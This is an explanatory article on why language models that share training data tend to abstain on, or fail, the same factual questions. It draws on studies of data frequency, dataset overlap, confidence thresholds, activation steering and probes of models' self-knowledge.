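# Why language models trained on shared data abstain on the same questions

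## What it means for two models to share a gap in knowledge

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people use such models to look up facts. A model that cannot supply a fact may invent one, or it may abstain by replying that it does not know. Two models that abstain on the same question co-abstain. Someone who gets no answer from one model may turn to another, but if both learned from much the same text, the second "I don't know" may add very little information to the first.

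Developers usually build a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. A fact such as a painter's birthplace ends up in the weights only because it helps the model predict sentences about the painter. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can recall from its weights, without documents or tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge by switching search off and asking questions such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree.

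Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), post-training usually starts with fine-tuning that teaches the model to follow instructions, followed by optimisation on human feedback and, more recently, rewards for answers that a program can verify. These stages also affect how readily a model abstains.

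A knowledge gap is a fact that a model cannot recall reliably, whether it then abstains or guesses. Every model has such gaps. A retrieval system can help by fetching documents from an outside collection and giving them to the model along with the question, so that the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Without retrieval, the model must rely on its weights alone.

### Abstention, refusal and questions without answers

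Models decline to answer for several reasons, most of them unrelated to missing facts. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it broadly as the refusal to answer a query and examines it from the perspectives of the query, the model's knowledge and human values. In the survey's formal scheme, a system gives each question corresponding scores between 0 and 1 for answerability, the model's confidence in its draft answer, and how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system abstains if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In other cases, it combines the scores using a rule chosen by the designer, and some systems use a simple cut-off. For confidence, that cut-off is the abstention threshold, the level below which a model declines to answer. The survey also allows for partial abstention, as when a model says it cannot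 answer but then offers a guess.

Abstention points to a knowledge gap only when it comes from low confidence. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well have the recipe in its weights, so researchers measure harm refusals separately. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives separate figures for harmful prompts (every model refuses more than 92%) and for factual questions that the models could not answer correctly. Combining the two would make assistants with similar safety training appear to share knowledge gaps.

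Two models may also abstain on the same question because nobody could answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues group their test questions into six situations that call for abstention: no agreed answer exists, the question rests on a false premise, the facts may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one of their examples, a dog owner states the dose of a medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Two good models should both decline to name a figure, so their agreement would not show what either had learned.

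*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, defines the distinction formally. It represents a piece of knowledge by the set Q of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. Let P(a | q) be the probability that a given model answers a when asked q. The knowledge is *model-specific unknown* if Q contains at least one pair and P(a | q) is below some small threshold ε for every pair. People know the fact, but the model is unlikely to give it however the question is phrased. The knowledge is *model-agnostic unknown* if Q is empty, because no human knows it.

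The survey considers one model at a time, but its definition extends easily to two models, which share a gap when the same fact is a model-specific unknown for both. A shared gap is harder to test for than to define, since nobody can try every phrasing. The survey uses the term prompt-sensitive knowledge for facts that a model produces under some wordings and misses under others. From a single abstention, a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the fact or would produce it if the question were worded differently.

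*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tests model-specific gaps in knowledge with 3,000 questions. A quarter of the questions concern events after the models' training data end, and another quarter concern obscure but documented facts. The remaining half concern invented people, places and works, or values that the researchers blacked out of a document. The invented entities don't fit this category well, because there is no fact for a model to lack. Obscurity is also only a rough guide to a gap, because 23.6% of replies to the obscure questions across 14 models were correct and unhedged.

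### One obscure question, two models

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. A question could enter the set only if two human annotators independently arrived at the same answer. A reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and "not attempted" covers both "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up.

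If models A and B receive the same question and neither can search, each has three possible outcomes, so the pair has nine.

| | B answers correctly | B answers wrongly | B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A answers correctly** | Both name Sugeno | Only A names Sugeno | **Split:** A is right, B abstains |
| **A answers wrongly** | Only B names Sugeno | Both are wrong, **perhaps with the same name** | **Split:** A is wrong, B abstains |
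| **A abstains** | **Split:** B is right, A abstains | **Split:** B is wrong, A abstains | **Co-abstention** |

Three of these results matter most for shared gaps: both models abstain, both give the same wrong name, or one abstains while the other answers. Suppose neither model's training text mentioned the 2010 award more than in passing. Both models then have the gap, and what the user sees depends on their thresholds for answering. If both thresholds are high, both models abstain. If both are low, both guess, and they may well guess the same name. Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, so the award's name suggests a famous neural-network researcher, but Sugeno, who won it, is known for his work on fuzzy systems. If one threshold is high and the other low, one model abstains and the other confidently gives a wrong name.

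When one model abstains and the other answers correctly, either only the second model could recall the fact or the first was needlessly cautious. In both cases, asking the second model was useful.

Thresholds differ a great deal between models that recall similar amounts. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions without tools and told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% correctly. Of the remaining questions, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, and they abstained or gave partial answers on the rest. The difference is larger in *KGHaluBench* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the description of the entity they were asked about 38.80% of the time, but Llama produced false material on 30.00% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%. By subtraction,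 Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%.

The threshold for abstaining can differ even within one set of weights. At an intermediate stage of post-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *Jais 3* correctly answered about 12% of the questions from Jackson and colleagues with low-effort reasoning and about 13% with high-effort reasoning. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 63% at low effort and 22% at high effort. It recalled roughly as much in both modes but abstained far more at high effort. The sampling settings also differed, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole change.

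Counting the questions on which two models both abstain will miss many of the gaps they share. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on the same 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic science, with an explicit option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, two models from the same developer. A model that never abstains cannot abstain on the same question as another model, however many facts it lacks. Two models that nearly always guess could share thousands of gaps and still rarely abstain together.

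The opposite error is to treat every abstention as a gap in knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on two-way questions where models had abstained by choosing an "Unknown" option. When the researchers removed that option and asked again, accuracy was around 66%, against 50% for random guessing. The paper concludes that the abstentions reflect a bias and not an inability. A sceptic would reply that this is only partly right, and simple arithmetic supports the objection. A model that knew the answer to 32% of these questions and guessed on the other 68% would also score 66%. On that reading, about a third of the abstentions hid usable knowledge and the rest marked real gaps.

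### What shared errors can tell us

Two models that share a gap in knowledge can both abstain on a question or both answer it wrongly, so studies of shared errors are relevant to co-abstention. If two models repeatedly fail on the same questions, there is reason to expect that they would also abstain on the same questions, provided that both were cautious enough to abstain where they now guess. This is an inference, because studies of shared errors do not measure co-abstention directly.

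Identical wrong answers don't always come from a shared gap in knowledge. Both models may have learned the same false claim from the same popular text, in which case they would answer confidently instead of abstaining. The answer key may also be wrong. *Jais 3* used three frontier models to audit 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed 5.3% of the items, about half of them because at least two of the models judged the official answer incorrect. One discarded item asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet five times. The official answer is 130, which assumes the 26 letters of English. A reader of the Arabic question would more naturally count 28 letters and answer 140, so two models that did this would have been recorded as sharing an error.

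The choice of questions can also create overlap. When Haas and colleagues trimmed SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, they kept only one from each group that relied on the same web page, preferring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Models from these three developers will fail on the same questions in such a set partly because the questions were chosen that way.

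Similar scores also don't establish a shared gap. Llama and Gemma each matched 38.80% of the descriptions, but in principle they could have matched descriptions of entirely different entities. To find out, a researcher has to compare the two models' responses question by question, as in the table above.

### Why a second check relies on independence

Two events are statistically independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, as with two coin tosses. Rain on one street is not independent of rain on the next.

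Suppose two models each answer one question in ten wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in a hundred, and a user who compares their answers has a good chance of noticing the other mistakes. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, both will be wrong on one question in ten, and the user won't find any of the mistakes by comparing answers, even though each model is as accurate as in the first case.

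Two competent models will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show dependence. A checker needs independence given the truth, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one model's mistakes do not help predict the other's. A similar condition applies to abstentions. A user who gets "I don't know" from model A and moves on to model B hopes that B is no less likely to answer because A failed, but a shared gap does make B less likely to answer.

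Developers also rely on this condition. The *Jais 3* team used two models from different families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, to judge training conversations and accepted a conversation only if both approved, reasoning that an error specific to one family is unlikely to be shared by the other. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't establish how many errors are specific to one family. The team found that the safeguard was not enough for factual questions about Arab countries, where neither the model that wrote the answer nor either judge caught some mistakes. For the topics most prone to error, the team checked answers against a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia instead of relying on the models' memory.

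## How training data decide which facts a model lacks

Whether two models lack the same fact depends first on their training text. A model tends to recall facts that appear often in its training text and miss those that appear once or never. Two models trained on the same web pages should therefore lack many of the same facts. But a fact that is rare in one collection of text is usually rare in others, so two models could both miss it even if they shared no training documents.

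### How repetition makes a fact recallable

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence." Just before the last word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then changes the model's weights slightly to make "Florence" more probable in that position. Because the model uses the same weights for every other sentence in the training data, later changes may undo this one.

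Another document might mention Dante's exile from Florence, and a third might list him among the city's famous sons. Each strengthens the link between Dante and Florence in a different context. After enough such documents, the link no longer depends on the wording of any one sentence, and the model can answer a question about Dante's birthplace even if that question never appeared in its training text.

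If the training text never mentions a poet's birthplace, the model still learns that a place name often follows "was born in" and that Italian poets mostly come from Italian towns. It can produce a plausible town, but nothing in its weights favours the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama guessed three different titles and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001, but anyone comparing their answers would have seen only that the models disagreed, not that all three had failed to recall the same fact.

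### Document counts and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how recall rises with repetition. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then asked models trivia questions without giving them documents to consult. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had roughly ten relevant training documents, and more than 55% of those that had roughly 10,000.

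The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. The researchers also considered whether questions about obscure facts are harder. Human annotators who had the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were probably not harder to understand. This comparison shows less about how hard the facts are to remember, because the models had to answer from memory.

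A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the training text itself affects which facts a model lacks. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining text, about 70% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had had many relevant documents. The deletion changed little on questions that had had only a few, because the first model had mostly failed those too, so a few documents are often not enough for a model to learn a fact.

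Larger models recall more, but the same researchers estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts. They extrapolated from one family of 2022 models, so the figure is a poor forecast for models trained with other methods and data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts, even though scaling has improved average performance.

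### Following facts through training

A document count does not show when a fact appeared in training or whether the model later forgot it. To study this, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia. It labelled the people, places and things in every passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and recorded the training step at which each passage appeared. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in training, but only 7.4% across all of PopQA, a question set mostly about obscure facts.

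The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or counts of either name alone. Larger models did better than smaller ones on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer facts. All 12 models were trained on the same text, so differences in data cannot explain this pattern.

Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared each result with the one before. Summed over these intervals, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in one to ten passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than a thousand. For the more frequent facts, it also did better when passages named the subject and answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions. Two models trained on the same documents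 in a different order might therefore lack different rare facts.

Frequency also affects what a model guesses. The training text of OLMo-2, an open family of models, mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on samples of this text, mixed with artificial comparison sentences, and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country mentioned more often in the text, in this case France. Evening out the mentions made this tendency much weaker, so the uneven text was one cause of it. With ordinary text, the tendency faded during training but never disappeared. The experiment tested comparison rather than recall, but it suggests one way two models that lack the same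 fact could arrive at the same wrong answer, since the more familiar name will usually be the same for both.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their model of training text consists of N statements, each pairing a question with an answer or with "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, s, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate satisfies

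error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term containing N accounts for chance in which statements the text includes, and it shrinks as the text grows. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to answers it rates above 1/m and the true total for those same answers, with questions weighted by how often people ask them. The paper argues that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

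If a training set contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so if δ is zero, the model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. A companion result shows that some calibrated method can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the limit in this case is close to what a model can achieve. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to about 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%.

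The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often questions will come up about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A model could err on these questions even if it had memorised every birthday in the text, so the proof does not require it to get the singletons wrong. Evidence that models also struggle with facts that appear only a few times in their training data comes from experiments such as the document counts above.

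The proof also assumes that correct answers are random and independent of each other, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that users' questions cover topics in the same proportions as the text. Many real facts don't fit these conditions well. For instance, a surname may hint at a birthplace and help the model guess it. Kalai and colleagues expect false statements and varied wording to push error rates above their limit.

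A model can avoid the limit by giving up calibration and abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, makes this point in arguing that invented answers are not inevitable. Even so, two models trained on the same statements will be missing the same birthdays, whether they abstain or guess.

### How much text collections have in common

Many public training collections begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares four of them. RefinedWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl, while RedPajama and Dolma add sources such as Wikipedia. The paper's own collection also starts from Common Crawl and borrows RefinedWeb's rules for discarding poor pages. Using the same rules can make both collections omit the same pages.

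Some collections also contain parts of others. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama came from C4. Its method matches complete texts, so it can miss copies. The paper suggests that formatting differences hid some of the overlap between C4 and the English part of a related multilingual collection.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used a looser test. They broke each document into overlapping strings of five characters and counted two documents as duplicates if the estimated similarity between their sets of strings was above 80%. Removing duplicates across seven Arabic collections cut the text by about 41%, from 300.9 billion to 177.8 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). The reduction was about 45% for Turkish and 42% for Hindi. The removal left 98.5% of an Arabic collection drawn from PDF files, but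 53.1% of one large web collection. These shares depend partly on processing order, because the method keeps the first copy it processes.

The same paper recommends a filter that would make collections more alike. It keeps only documents that at least two collections contain, on the theory that repeated selection is a sign of quality. Models trained on the filtered Arabic text scored better than those trained on the best single collection, 0.161 against 0.154. But the filter kept only 54.1 billion of the 177.8 billion tokens, and it removed any facts that appeared only in the discarded documents.

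Two collections can cover the same facts without sharing documents, so document overlap is an imperfect measure of shared knowledge. For a closer measure, Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections and compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.97 between the Pile, which EleutherAI used for its GPT-Neo models, and the English part of ROOTS, which BigScience used for BLOOM. A question with few relevant documents in one of these collections therefore usually had few in the other.

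This is strong evidence that collections share a pattern of coverage, but weaker evidence for the rarest facts. The researchers dropped questions for which they found no relevant documents because they suspected errors in their software, and most of the remaining questions concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Two rankings can agree closely over that range and still differ on which obscure facts are missing.

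Closed models are harder to study this way. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training text, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated its document counts by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a public collection assembled in a similar way. They warned that the estimates might be wrong and that they could not be sure how large the models were or whether OpenAI had fine-tuned them.

### Why two models may miss the same fact

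Some facts are rare because few people have written about them. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted questions by how well known their subjects were and found that GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B, from different developers, both became less accurate as the subjects became more obscure. On academic topics, where even the best-known subjects receive little public attention, GPT-4 answered 16% of questions about those subjects correctly and Llama 2 answered 13%. These scores don't show whether the models failed the same questions, but if rarity caused the low scores, a third model trained on entirely different documents would probably do little better.

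Other facts are on the web but missing from the collections that developers use. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages and PDF files and reports that 88% of its documents had no likely match in the German training collections used for comparison. Some of the facts in those documents presumably appear in the training collections in other words, so the share of missing facts must be smaller. When a fact is missing, a model trained on the academic collection would be more likely to supply it than a second general-purpose model. A tester who suspects an omission can look for pages that state the fact and then check whether the training collections contain them.

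Two models may also lack the same fact because it concerns an event after both of their training cutoffs, the dates after which their developers added no more text. This can happen even if the models have no training documents in common and the press covered the event widely. Comparing the date of the event with the two cutoffs is enough to identify this case, and a model with a later cutoff may well know the answer. A model may also treat an event from the last weeks before its cutoff like an obscure fact, even if the event later becomes famous, because little had been written about it by then.

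### How to tell whether shared text is the cause

Overlap alone is weak evidence that two models shared training data, because models trained on separate text also tend to lack the same obscure facts. Suppose there are 1,000 questions. Half concern facts that every large collection covers, and half concern obscure facts that each have a 40% chance of being absent from any given collection. Assume also that a model lacks a fact exactly when its training text does. Each model then lacks about 200 facts. Two models trained on the same text lack the same 200. Two models trained on separately gathered text both lack about 80 (500 × 0.4 × 0.4). If each model's gaps fell at random across all 1,000 questions, two models would have about 40 in common.

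In this example, rarity alone doubles the overlap that chance would produce, and sharing text raises it from 80 to 200. A researcher who found 200 shared gaps and compared them only with the chance figure would overestimate the effect of shared text. The right comparison is with two models of similar size and training method that learned from separate documents. This comparison is hard to make with released models, such as those in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), because their developers changed many things besides the data.

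In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled comparison on much simpler systems. They trained classifiers on records such as German credit contracts and US census responses to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. In one condition, all the classifiers learned from the same set of records, while in the other, each learned from its own set of the same size, drawn from the same source. They then divided the share of people whom every classifier failed by the share expected if the classifiers failed independently. If every classifier failed 3% of people and the expected share was 1%, the score would be 3.

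Sharing records generally raised this score, while the classifiers' separate error rates hardly changed. In some of the census tests, however, separate records produced as much overlap as shared ones, or more. The difference also shrank as the sets grew, since large samples from one source resemble each other. Web-scale collections are enormous samples, so training two models on the same pages may matter little for well-covered facts. It is more likely to matter for obscure facts, because even an enormous collection may contain only one page about a minor poet, or none.

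Sharing more training data does not always lead models to share more failures. In a second set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues compared image classifiers built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a large set of captioned images, with classifiers trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities. The classifiers built on CLIP had more training data in common but failed on the same photographs less often, relative to chance. The researchers suggest that the broader data kept them from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Extra shared text might similarly reduce the gaps that two language models have in common, if it covers facts that both would otherwise lack.

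*Double Trouble* (2026) trained language models on English plus one of eight other languages, and varied how much text they shared by replacing shared English documents with separate sets. It measured how much the models differed in which items lay closest together in their internal representations. Replacing the documents had a similar effect whether translation quality was high or low. But models can organise language differently and still contain the same facts, so this measure cannot show whether separate documents led to different gaps in what the models learned.

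A more direct test could adapt the deletion method of Kandpal and colleagues. A researcher would choose facts that two otherwise identical models both recall. For each fact, the researcher would delete the relevant documents from one model's training text, the other's, or both, and then retrain the models. If missing text causes the gaps, each model should lose only the facts deleted from its own text, so the two should share gaps only for facts deleted from both.

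## How a model decides to abstain

Missing training text explains why a model cannot recall a fact, but not whether it then abstains or guesses. Researchers usually explain that choice with a confidence signal, a measurable feature of the model that tends to be higher when its answer is right, and an abstention threshold, the level of confidence below which the model abstains. A model that is 60% confident that Michio Sugeno won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award will name him if its threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 70%.

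If two models have different confidence thresholds for answering, they can abstain on different questions even when they share the same gaps in knowledge. Models that know different facts may still abstain on the same questions if their confidence falls whenever a question looks obscure.

### Changing a model's confidence

Low confidence and abstention could occur together without one causing the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in a four-phase experiment. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. For example, the options for a question about the Rosenblatt Award were Linus Pauling, "Michael" Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter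 version of Qwen all answered the same 1,000 questions.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to its choice, then rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right on a separate set of questions. In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They told the models in the new prompt that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question did have one.

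With this option available, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The researchers modelled its choices as

probability of abstaining = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and the researchers chose the β values that best fitted GPT-4o's behaviour. Confidence is the rescaled figure from the first phase, before the model had the option of abstaining. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, so this was its implied threshold. Around that point, the chance of abstaining changed gradually, falling by about 12 percentage points when confidence rose by 10.

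Many of these abstentions were not due to gaps in knowledge. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and only 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain. If it got the same number of those chosen questions right in both phases, it had earlier answered about 337 of the 566 questions it later declined correctly, or 60%. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easier when one of the four options, such as Golden Gate, is implausible.

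In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations from 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence, did the same for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added a small multiple of the difference to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted the multiple to lower its confidence.

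Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 7.0% when the researchers raised its confidence and 66.5% when they lowered it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered moved much less, from 53.7% to 59.2%. The researchers never altered Gemma's weights, so its stored knowledge stayed the same. If one copy of Gemma had its confidence raised this much and another had it lowered, both would lack the same knowledge, but they could both abstain on at most 7.0% of the questions.

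The researchers may have changed something other than Gemma's confidence. They defined high and low confidence by the margin between the probabilities of its best answer and the abstain option, so the difference in activations may include a general tendency to pick that option. They tried to separate this tendency from confidence statistically, and attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the answers and 26% to a change in how Gemma acted on its confidence. But this measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, so the 67% figure is partly circular. The experiment is strong evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this state is Gemma's confidence in its answer.

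The study also leaves open where confidence comes from. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did, but the researchers measured difficulty by asking GPT-4o each question 20 times with the options shuffled. They therefore compared GPT-4o's confidence on one attempt with its own average success. This comparison cannot show whether its confidence depended on its own memory or on features that would make a question hard for any model.

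### Does confidence reflect a model's own memory?

A model might have low confidence because it failed to recall a fact, or because the question is of a kind that models usually get wrong, such as one that contains an unfamiliar name or asks for an exact date. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need questions that one model can answer and another can't.

Researchers ran an early test of this kind in 2022 on two models with the same design and 12 billion parameters each. They trained one on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset and the other on a single copy of that dataset mixed with a larger body of lower-quality web text. They then fine-tuned each model to estimate, from a trivia question alone, the probability that it knew the answer. The estimates rose when the researchers supplied a relevant Wikipedia article, so they were not fixed properties of the questions.

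The two models, A and B, got many of the same questions right and wrong. In the test portion of TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, A alone was right on 650 and B alone on 826. The models gave the following average estimates of their own knowledge on these questions, which are called the disagreement subset.

| | Questions only A answered correctly | Questions only B answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
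| **A's average estimate** | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| **B's average estimate** | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates to the questions that it could answer itself. If the estimates had depended only on general difficulty, both models would have given higher estimates to whichever group of questions was easier, so something specific to each model affected its estimate. The effect was small. A's estimates were 0.055 higher on questions it answered correctly than on questions it got wrong, and B's were 0.068 higher.

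The researchers also fine-tuned both models to predict A's results, then both to predict B's. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model being predicted answered correctly than to one it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A and B predicted A's results equally well, at 0.863. B predicted its own results at 0.872, compared with 0.846 for A. If memory were the main source of these predictions, each model should have had a clear advantage in predicting itself.

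Later work on larger models found even less sign of such an advantage. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, no better than Qwen's 78.2%. When they also saw the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the material.

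The two accuracy figures are weak evidence that models tend to get similar questions wrong. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. A comparison by Xiao and colleagues is better evidence. They trained one small model on the records of eight others, from several developers. With the same total amount of training, it predicted success from the question alone about two percentage points more accurately than small models trained on one record each. The records of other models could help only if those models tended to get similar questions wrong.

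### What agreement between models can hide

If two models usually succeed and fail together, a good predictor of one model's correctness will also be a good predictor of the other's. A comparison across all questions could then miss a real difference between them. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with three models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The study did not measure abstention.

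The researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, before it began to answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from those activations whether a given model would answer correctly. One probe might predict Llama's success from Llama's activations, and another might predict it from Gemma's. If Llama's activations contained information about its memory that Gemma's lacked, the first probe should have done better.

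On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma was a partial exception, since its own activations were slightly better than the other models' at predicting its success on factual questions. But when one model's activations were used to predict another's success, Gemma's usually worked best, so they may just have contained more information about how hard a question was.

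The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, each model's own activations now had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was about 5%, which is the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closed:

share of gap closed = (own AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC)

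There was no advantage for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem comes from its structure, which any model can read in the question. Factual success depends partly on whether a particular model can retrieve a particular fact. The results from different layers fit this account. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where previous research suggests that models retrieve facts.

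An advantage of 5% is small, and the underlying AUCs are low. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining gap. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe, which is chance, and about 0.53 for Gemma's own. They are averages over all the layers tested, and at the best layer Gemma's advantage reached 0.081.

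The disagreement subset also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, the outside model is right exactly when the target model is wrong, so any information the probe picks up about what the outside model can recall leads it to the wrong prediction. The gap is still evidence that the models' activations contain different information about what each can recall. But it poorly estimates how much a model's own activations would help on ordinary questions, where the full test sets showed little or no benefit.

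All three studies suggest that confidence depends mostly on features that other models can also detect. In the 2022 test and the disagreement subsets, the model's own memory also contributed, though less, at least for facts. None of the studies tested today's largest models, whose memory signals could be stronger.

### How models can abstain on facts that one of them knows

When confidence mostly reflects general difficulty, two models can both abstain on a question that one of them could have answered. Suppose models A and B can each recall the answers to 40 of 100 obscure questions. If the two sets of 40 overlap only by chance, both models can answer 16 of the questions, and neither can answer 36. Assume, using the averages from the 2022 test, that each model's confidence is 0.47 when it can recall the answer and 0.41 when it cannot. The number of abstentions then depends on the threshold.

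| Threshold | Each model abstains on | Both abstain on | Questions that neither can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.44 | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 36 |

Only the middle threshold makes the models' joint abstentions match their shared gaps, the questions neither can answer. At 0.50, both models abstain on all 100 questions, although at least one model could have answered 64 of them. At 0.35, neither model abstains at all, even on the 36 questions that neither can answer.

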